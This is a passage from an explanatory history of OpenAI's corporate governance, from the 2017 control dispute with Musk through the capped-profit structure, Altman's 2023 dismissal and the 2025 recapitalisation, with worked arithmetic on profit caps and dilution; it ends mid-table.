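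They then had to decide who would control the company. In late August Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that they could accept Musk's control for two or three years, but wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk was annoyed and asked her to encourage them to start their own company. By early September he was asking for 50–60% of the equity. He also wanted to be chief executive, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024).

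On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board. The first investors would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold most of those investors' shares. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

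However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block an appointment. With four of the first seven seats, Musk's side could have refused every new member and kept its majority indefinitely. The other directors could also have blocked new members, but that would only have preserved his majority.

Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought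 it would be a mistake to adopt a structure that would let Musk create one.

Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual. Their argument is stronger for one or two founders than for a whole staff, since OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave.

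They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that he had been a useful counterweight to Musk, but that they could not fully trust his judgment. They did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from pushing harder on control.

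In his private notes from that month, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also listed two things that accepting Musk's terms would destroy, their ability to choose and the economics. Brockman may have sincerely feared a dictatorship, but he also had a financial reason to turn Musk down.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said they could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

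### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

In October, by OpenAI's account, Musk asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. They never agreed. Musk then argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have provided an immediate $1 billion budget. The staff did not want to work there, and Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out in September that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return, whatever OpenAI's mission required.

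The founders briefly considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, which worried OpenAI's safety staff. Musk, who according to OpenAI had supported the idea at first, rejected it at the end of January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy, by then at Tesla, suggested using Tesla as a "cash cow", with revenue from self-driving vehicles paying for AI research. He also warned that outside investors might push a for-profit in the wrong directions. Musk forwarded Karpathy's message and called Tesla the only path that could even hope to compete with Google.

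Musk left the board on 20 February. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed his departure to a possible future conflict with Tesla's work on AI and did not mention the dispute over money and control. He continued to pay OpenAI's rent. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering alongside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its resources changed dramatically.

### Two readings of the same notes

In his later lawsuit, Musk accused his co-founders of turning a charity into a closed, profit-seeking business after assuring him that they would not. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit himself, and had left when he could not control it. Both sides relied on Brockman's notes.

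According to notes of a call in September 2017, Musk referred to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". He quoted the phrase in his court filing to show that he had insisted OpenAI remain philanthropic. OpenAI published a longer extract from the notes, in which he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that would be philanthropic but have a corporate form. He also said that the nonprofit should continue to exist in some form. The extract supports OpenAI's claim that he was open to a for-profit, though at the time he expected to run it.

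Brockman's notes from November are more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose, and that they wanted Musk out. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because this would be a lie if they changed it three months later. Musk took this as an admission that the assurances he had received were false. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why they should not make the commitment Musk wanted, and that they never made it.

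OpenAI also maintains that their preference for a for-profit was no secret. That is hard to reconcile with another line in the notes, where Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The judge thought the notes could support a finding of deception and let the case go to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, and did not decide who was right about 2017.

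Even if Musk's interpretation is right, the assurances could account for only a small part of the money he gave OpenAI. He stopped his quarterly payments in 2017, when he began to suspect that he was being "swindled". After leaving the board, he gave just under $10 million, all of it for rent.

### What the donors could control

The donors held no shares and could not get their money back. They could refuse to give more, but OpenAI could look for other donors, as it did when Hoffman stepped in. A board seat gave Musk or Karnofsky a vote and access to information, but not the power to overrule the other directors. It also obliged them to serve the charity's mission rather than their own wishes as donors.

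Donors can also attach conditions to a gift. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with such restrictions, but Musk testified that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. The judge found enough evidence to leave the question for trial. A written agreement would have narrowed the dispute. OpenAI's founding certificate gave donors little to rely on, since it promised only that the corporation would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

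In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, asked his colleagues whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". According to emails quoted in the court's order, he could not imagine that the donors had paid to gather researchers in an open project so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

### The 2018 Charter

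Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before its release, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". OpenAI promises in the Charter to use any influence it gains over AGI to benefit everyone, and not to enable uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says that its primary duty is to humanity and that it will try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

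The Charter's clause on concentrated power applies to the uses of AI. It does not limit how many votes or board seats one person may hold at OpenAI, a limit Brockman and Sutskever had asked for in August 2017. Musk could therefore have accepted the Charter and still had the majority he wanted. The Charter also does not define "unduly" or name anyone outside OpenAI who could enforce the clause.

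## The 2019 capped-profit company: who was to get the profits and who held the power

In March 2019, eleven months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI moved most of its staff, around 100 people, into a new company that could take money from investors. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and salaries, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, which the nonprofit's board would control and which would pass any profits above a set limit to the nonprofit.

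### The entities and their owners

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, a business in which limited partners supply money or work and share the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions. OpenAI's investors and employees became limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned.

OpenAI later added another layer to its corporate structure. Microsoft held its stake in an operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. The nonprofit, the employees and the other investors owned the rest through a holding company, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

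| Entity | Who owned it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) | Nobody | Its own board |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI LP, and later the holding company | Investors, employees and the nonprofit | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority) | OpenAI GP LLC |

Like the holder of Larkfield's special share, the nonprofit could keep control without a large share of the profits. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) worked out from the nonprofit's tax filings that its financial interest was 50% or less. The operating company had chosen to pay tax as a corporation, so its commercial income did not count as the nonprofit's.

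Investors and employees had to accept these terms in writing. Their paperwork began with a large purple box stating that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner had no obligation to make one and could put all the income back into research. The operating company's agreement also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

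### A limit of 100 times the investment

OpenAI limited its first round of investors to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment:

$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

The investor could collect up to $1 billion and nothing after that. Employees had limits too, though OpenAI did not publish them.

If V is the total value OpenAI pays out and C is the sum of everyone's capped claims, a simplified rule for the nonprofit's share is:

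nonprofit's share = max(0, V − C)

With the $10 million investor as the only claimant, C is $1 billion. If OpenAI paid out $600 million, the investor would get all of it. If it paid out $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. If a second investor put in $100 million with a limit of 20 times, C would rise by $2 billion, and the nonprofit's share of the same $5 billion would fall to $2 billion. Each new investment therefore reduced the amount left for the nonprofit, even at a lower multiple, unless the money increased OpenAI's value by at least as much as the new claim.

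Under this rule, the nonprofit would receive a fortune only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Even a great success short of that would leave it with little or nothing. OpenAI defended the high limit by citing the risk its first investors were taking. It also expected AGI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe those investors. TechCrunch thought a limit of 10 or 20 times the investment might have worked as well, and reported complaints that the profits were "limited" in name only.

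Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had a similar reaction when her company was about to invest in July 2019. She told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her email is among the court documents that GeekWire, a technology news site, examined for its history of the partnership.

### Later limits and the order of payment

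OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently meaning the cap on new investments. The terms reported for Microsoft in January 2023 fit that description. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents from the deal, reported that Microsoft could make up to $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times its money.

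Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, set out the order in which OpenAI would distribute any profits:

1. The earliest investors would get back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share would drop to 49% until it had made $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, until they had made about $150 billion.
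4. As each group reached its limit, its share would pass to the nonprofit.

Adding the two limits gives a C of about $242 billion, so under the simplified rule the nonprofit would get nothing until OpenAI had paid out that much. Under the reported order, the nonprofit would have started collecting sooner, once Microsoft reached its limit. Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion of capital after about $17 billion of profits and reached its $92 billion limit after $180–205 billion, depending on whether that limit included the capital. The nonprofit would then have collected about half of all profits while staff and other investors were still collecting theirs. The simplified rule gives the correct total for the nonprofit only once everyone has reached their limit.

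OpenAI was very far from these sums in 2023. It had projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against costs of $544.5 million. It could also reinvest its profits instead of distributing them, in which case V might stay at zero for years.

The limits may not have been fixed, either. In *Non-profit motives* (2023), The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce this, and it is unclear whether the change covered every investor. If it applied to the first round, ten annual increases would have raised the limit from 100 times the investment to about 620 times, and the investor who put in $10 million could have collected about $6.2 billion. A limit that grows this fast might never restrict an investor who is willing to wait. Nobody reached it, because OpenAI abolished the caps in the October 2025 recapitalisation.

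### Microsoft's money and computers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It did not disclose the 2021 investment until 2023. In exchange for the 2019 investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and gained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

Fear of Google drove Microsoft's decision to invest, as it had driven OpenAI's founding. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far the company trailed Google in training models. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Hood expected Microsoft to make money mainly from OpenAI's payments for computing rather than from the capped investment.

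By the time of the 2026 trial in Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to Quartz (2026). That was most of what it had invested, and none of it depended on OpenAI making a profit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning papers from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on the investment itself, the full amount its cap allowed.

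Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and one of its executives, Michael Wetter, testified that it had "zero voting rights". But under the 2019 partnership agreement, certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could veto these decisions, which included changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The veto gave Microsoft some control over the company, but it could not appoint a director, choose the chief executive or prevent his dismissal.

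Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's daily priorities came from OpenAI's need for the next investment. Altman wrote to Microsoft in February 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify an investment of as much as $10 billion. Some former employees told Kahn that pressure to work on language models had grown after the 2019 deal because those models could make money soonest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that the partnership had kept OpenAI less commercial than it would otherwise have been, because it could use Microsoft's sales force instead of hiring thousands of salespeople.

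### The AGI clause

When OpenAI announced the 2019 deal, it tried to limit how long Microsoft's rights would last by offering to license only "pre-AGI" technology. Its website later said that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system (Fortune, 2024). A majority of the directors could therefore, at least on paper, deny OpenAI's largest investor access to what might be the company's most valuable technology.

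The Charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test. Under a 2023 agreement that The Information described a year later, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion.

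This test reversed the purpose of the clause. The original version let the board withhold a powerful technology from commercial use, whatever the cost to Microsoft. Under the profit test, the board could do so only once the technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full. The $100 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the $242 billion of limits in the deal documents, perhaps because it counted only some of the investors. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and Willison concludes that their new agreement of April 2026 ended the clause.

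### Safeguards on the board

OpenAI adopted two rules in 2019 to keep its directors loyal to the mission. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payments to investors and employees.

The board had eight members at the time, and only Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. Up to three directors could have held stakes, and if three did, the other five would have decided on any proposal to pay out profits.

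These rules covered only directors' votes and one kind of financial interest. A director could still have other business with OpenAI or depend on its chief executive for information. Helen Toner, who joined the board later, has accused Altman of failing to tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She and another director, Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner testified that she was used to the board not being very informed. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

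Nor did the rules do anything about employees. Hundreds of them had claims on the profits and no vote, but they could leave.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any fellow director without warning. The three departures had reduced that majority from five votes to four, so Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could remove a director by voting together.

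On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that they would dismiss Altman the next day and wanted her to take over temporarily.

At noon California time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman it had dismissed him, and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company hours later, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Microsoft had learned of the decision from Murati only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

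On Saturday 18 November, Altman and the board discussed his return. That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that his staff had prepared a new subsidiary that could "support Sam in whatever way is needed" and planned to register it on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team, matching their pay and the shares they had not yet earned, would cost roughly $25 billion, an average of about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

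Many employees had also been expecting to sell some of their shares, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its reported valuation in January.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, pushed for a new board. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible merger of the two companies, but he refused. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

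On Monday 20 November, 745 employees, about 97% of the staff, signed a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal. Only three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal still supported it.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on a new board. When Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Nadella acknowledged in testimony that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors (Wired, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, 2026). On the night of the 21st, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

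The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back. Microsoft gained an observer who could attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft's Smith had called Summers "too risky", but Altman accepted him to get a settlement. Thrive's share purchase later went ahead.

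### The review and the 2026 testimony

Altman had agreed to an outside review of his conduct. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and OpenAI returned him to the board and added three new directors. A board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive even when it does not have to, so this conclusion does not show that the old directors were wrong. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

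Much of that evidence came out in 2026 at the trial of Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering proof of Altman's dishonesty and had discussed removing him with Murati "for a long time". His document ran to 52 pages, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and cited Altman's resistance to oversight and senior managers' complaints among her concerns, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

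Two of the strongest complaints in this testimony came from the executives in charge of OpenAI's science and technology, which makes it difficult to dismiss the affair as a quarrel between cautious outsiders and a company that wanted to move faster. Both had also fallen out with Altman, who had reduced Sutskever's role a month before the dismissal. Still, a nonprofit's directors may reasonably remove a chief executive they cannot rely on for information, whatever they think of his strategy. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that the board could not accept incomplete or unreliable information from Altman.

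The witnesses were much more critical of how the directors had handled the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of their reasons. Sutskever, who had helped to plan it, criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice. He changed sides because he feared that OpenAI would collapse.

### Why the board could not make its decision stick

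One explanation is that the board's legal power could never have been enough, because OpenAI depended on staff and computers that the board could not be sure of keeping. The staff knew how to build the models. Microsoft owned the computers, had a licence to the existing technology and could pay the staff. If most of the employees had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept control of a company with very few people in it. Shares that employees have not yet earned usually discourage them from quitting, but Microsoft was preparing to match those shares. Microsoft didn't need its veto over major decisions, which did not cover the choice of chief executive.

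Aprill and colleagues take a similar view, concluding that Altman had gained so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge. They also thought the staff letter would have meant more if the signatories had not been hoping to sell their shares. That financial interest does make the letter poor evidence about who was right. But employees who sincerely believed in Altman had as much reason to sign as those worried about the share sale, and we cannot tell from the signatures how many there were of each.

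The other explanation is that the directors' power was valid but failed because they used it badly. They had a 52-page document and the support of two senior executives, yet gave the public one vague sentence. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare and lost her support over the weekend. They did not involve Microsoft, whose cooperation any new chief executive would need. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The board might have kept more of the staff if it had explained itself first, and waiting until the share sale was complete would have given employees one less reason to revolt.

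If the directors had consulted widely, though, Altman might have heard of the plan and organised his supporters before the vote. A fuller explanation would also have exposed the executives who had complained, and might have led to a lawsuit. Nobody knows whether better preparation would have reduced 745 signatures to 400 or to 700, and OpenAI might not have survived the loss of even 400 people.

The directors still had some bargaining power, because no investor or employee could legally overrule them and Altman needed their agreement to return. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for about four months and obtained the outside review. These gains suggest that formal control had some value, but they were short-lived. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

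The mishandling probably explains why so many staff turned against the board so quickly, but the board could not respond effectively because of OpenAI's structure. Any company can face a walkout, though an ordinary board may have large shareholders who will pay to keep staff or hire replacements. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back, and the nonprofit had no comparable resources of its own. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Microsoft thought it would cost $25 billion to take on OpenAI's team, nearly 190 times the total that donors had given the nonprofit from 2016 to 2020.

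## The 2025 recapitalisation: what the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's brief dismissal, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan. Under the final deal in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, a veto on safety matters and 26% of the shares. It lost its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns and most of its authority over commercial decisions.

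### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over OpenAI's technology than any other minority shareholder.

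OpenAI restructured mainly because it needed more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

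In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. Those who did invest had contracts that made their funding conditional on changing the structure soon. According to McKay, in *OpenAI Reverses Course on Corporate Structure, Will Keep Nonprofit Control*, some of them might be able to reclaim $6.6 billion or earn 9% interest if the outcome did not satisfy them. Interest on the whole sum would be nearly $600 million a year.

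These conditions put real pressure on the board, but OpenAI had agreed to them. They also don't show that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control. The complaint OpenAI described in its letter was about the lack of ordinary, easily understood shares, which a company can issue no matter who appoints its directors.

### The case against the plan

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, was among the first to object. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that he worried a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to keep guiding product decisions, including prices and safety measures.

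In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. In *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), they argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI therefore could not justify the plan merely by showing that it would help the company build AGI.

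They also pointed out that the power to enforce the directors' duty to the public would pass from the attorneys general to the PBC's shareholders, who would usually want more profit. They argued that no amount of money would advance the charity's purpose more than control of one of the world's leading AI companies.

Altman's own testimony helped critics of the restructuring. In May 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. He listed nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a board with an independent majority, the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. OpenAI had not explained why these safeguards had become obstacles by the following year.

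OpenAI's letter to California answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that raised similar points. OpenAI argued that if it could not raise enough capital, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. It cited the more than $12 billion that Musk had raised for xAI, and Meta's and Google's plans to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion in 2025. It also accused Musk and other powerful critics of serving their own commercial interests.

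The argument about competition is somewhat persuasive, because a charity that controls a failing developer has little influence over how others build AGI. But it justifies only the changes OpenAI needed to make to raise the money.

### The May 2025 reversal

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all (OpenAI, 2025). Altman told employees that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. He later said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*). His remark is good evidence that OpenAI had not needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise capital.

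OpenAI still intended to abolish the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". However, if competition holds profits down, investors are less likely to reach their caps. The caps matter most to investors if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which Altman now considered less likely.

A week later, Not For Private Gain objected that the directors of an ordinary PBC would not have to put the mission first, even if the nonprofit appointed them. The October terms require OpenAI's directors to put the mission first on safety and security, but not in the rest of the business.

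The nonprofit's proposed stake grew during the negotiations. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts at 9–19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. In September, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) announced that the stake would exceed $100 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject that offer too, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. The final stake was worth about $130 billion.

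### California's terms

Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025, the Foundation's Class N shares carry the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but that power is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain explains that the PBC's founding certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

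If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% at first made such a vote hard to win without its support. The other shareholders held 74%, so they would have needed about 90% of their shares (66.7 ÷ 74) to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Even so, a director who expects to face such a vote has some reason to keep investors happy.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors. These rules protect the Foundation from the PBC, but the Foundation's own board may still give up the Class N shares.

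On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests that they must weigh on other questions. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost $3 billion in sales. The directors could not count the stockholders' loss as a reason against the delay. They might still argue that the $3 billion would help pay for the mission, since OpenAI often links its commercial success to its mission. The restriction may therefore constrain directors less in practice than its wording suggests. It also doesn't cover decisions such as lobbying, where profit and mission can conflict too.

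The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. OpenAI must also give it, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's exact powers. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may not serve on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

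Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 or someone on it at the deadline.

The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list does not expressly mention giving up the Class N shares, though that would probably count as a change of control. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the proposal.

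Other clauses require regular meetings with the attorney general's office and an annual public report on the PBC's progress towards the mission. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent.

In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation. That promise held only if OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, the financial terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board gave its approval. He did not rule that the transaction was lawful, and he reserved all his rights.

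### Delaware's terms

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published very similar terms the next day. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her review began in October 2024, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The rules on safety decisions and the SSC match California's. Delaware requires at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, to stay off the PBC's board. California's terms set the same number but include the word "current". Delaware also requires advance notice of significant governance changes.

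Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Its members most regretted that the nonprofit had lost its special right to govern AGI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His complaint is about how directors behave, which the agreements could not settle in advance.

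### Ownership, dilution and Microsoft

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27% and others 47%. Microsoft's previous claim was capped at $92 billion, according to terms reported in 2023. Its new shares were worth about $135 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, and their value had no cap.

The Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others, which is called dilution. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). If that valuation included the new money, the investors bought about 14% of the company:

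122 ÷ 852 = 14.3%

26% × (1 − 0.143) = 22.3%

Assuming OpenAI issued no other shares, the Foundation's stake would then have been worth about $190 billion, $60 billion more than at the closing. Not For Private Gain (2026) gave a similar estimate in September, of close to $200 billion.

Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's Class N shares, but it makes it easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the Foundation held 22%, removal would need the votes of about 86% of the other shareholders' shares, instead of 90%.

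OpenAI also had to settle with Microsoft, which could veto changes to OpenAI's structure. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. It lost its rights to any consumer hardware OpenAI might make.

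Microsoft's other rights no longer excluded AGI, so the AGI clause had already lost most of its effect before the April 2026 agreement, which Willison reads as ending the clause. The Foundation can still stop a release through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but only for safety or security reasons.

### The nonprofit's claim before and after

Under the simplified rule for the profit caps, the nonprofit received V − C, the total value OpenAI paid out minus everyone's capped claims, or nothing if C was larger. With 26% of ordinary shares, it receives 0.26V. The two claims are equal when:

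V − C = 0.26V

0.74V = C

V = C ÷ 0.74

OpenAI has never published C. If C were $1 trillion, the old claim would pay more once V exceeded about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value, V | Old claim, V − C | New claim, 0.26V |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 trillion | nothing | $0.22 trillion |
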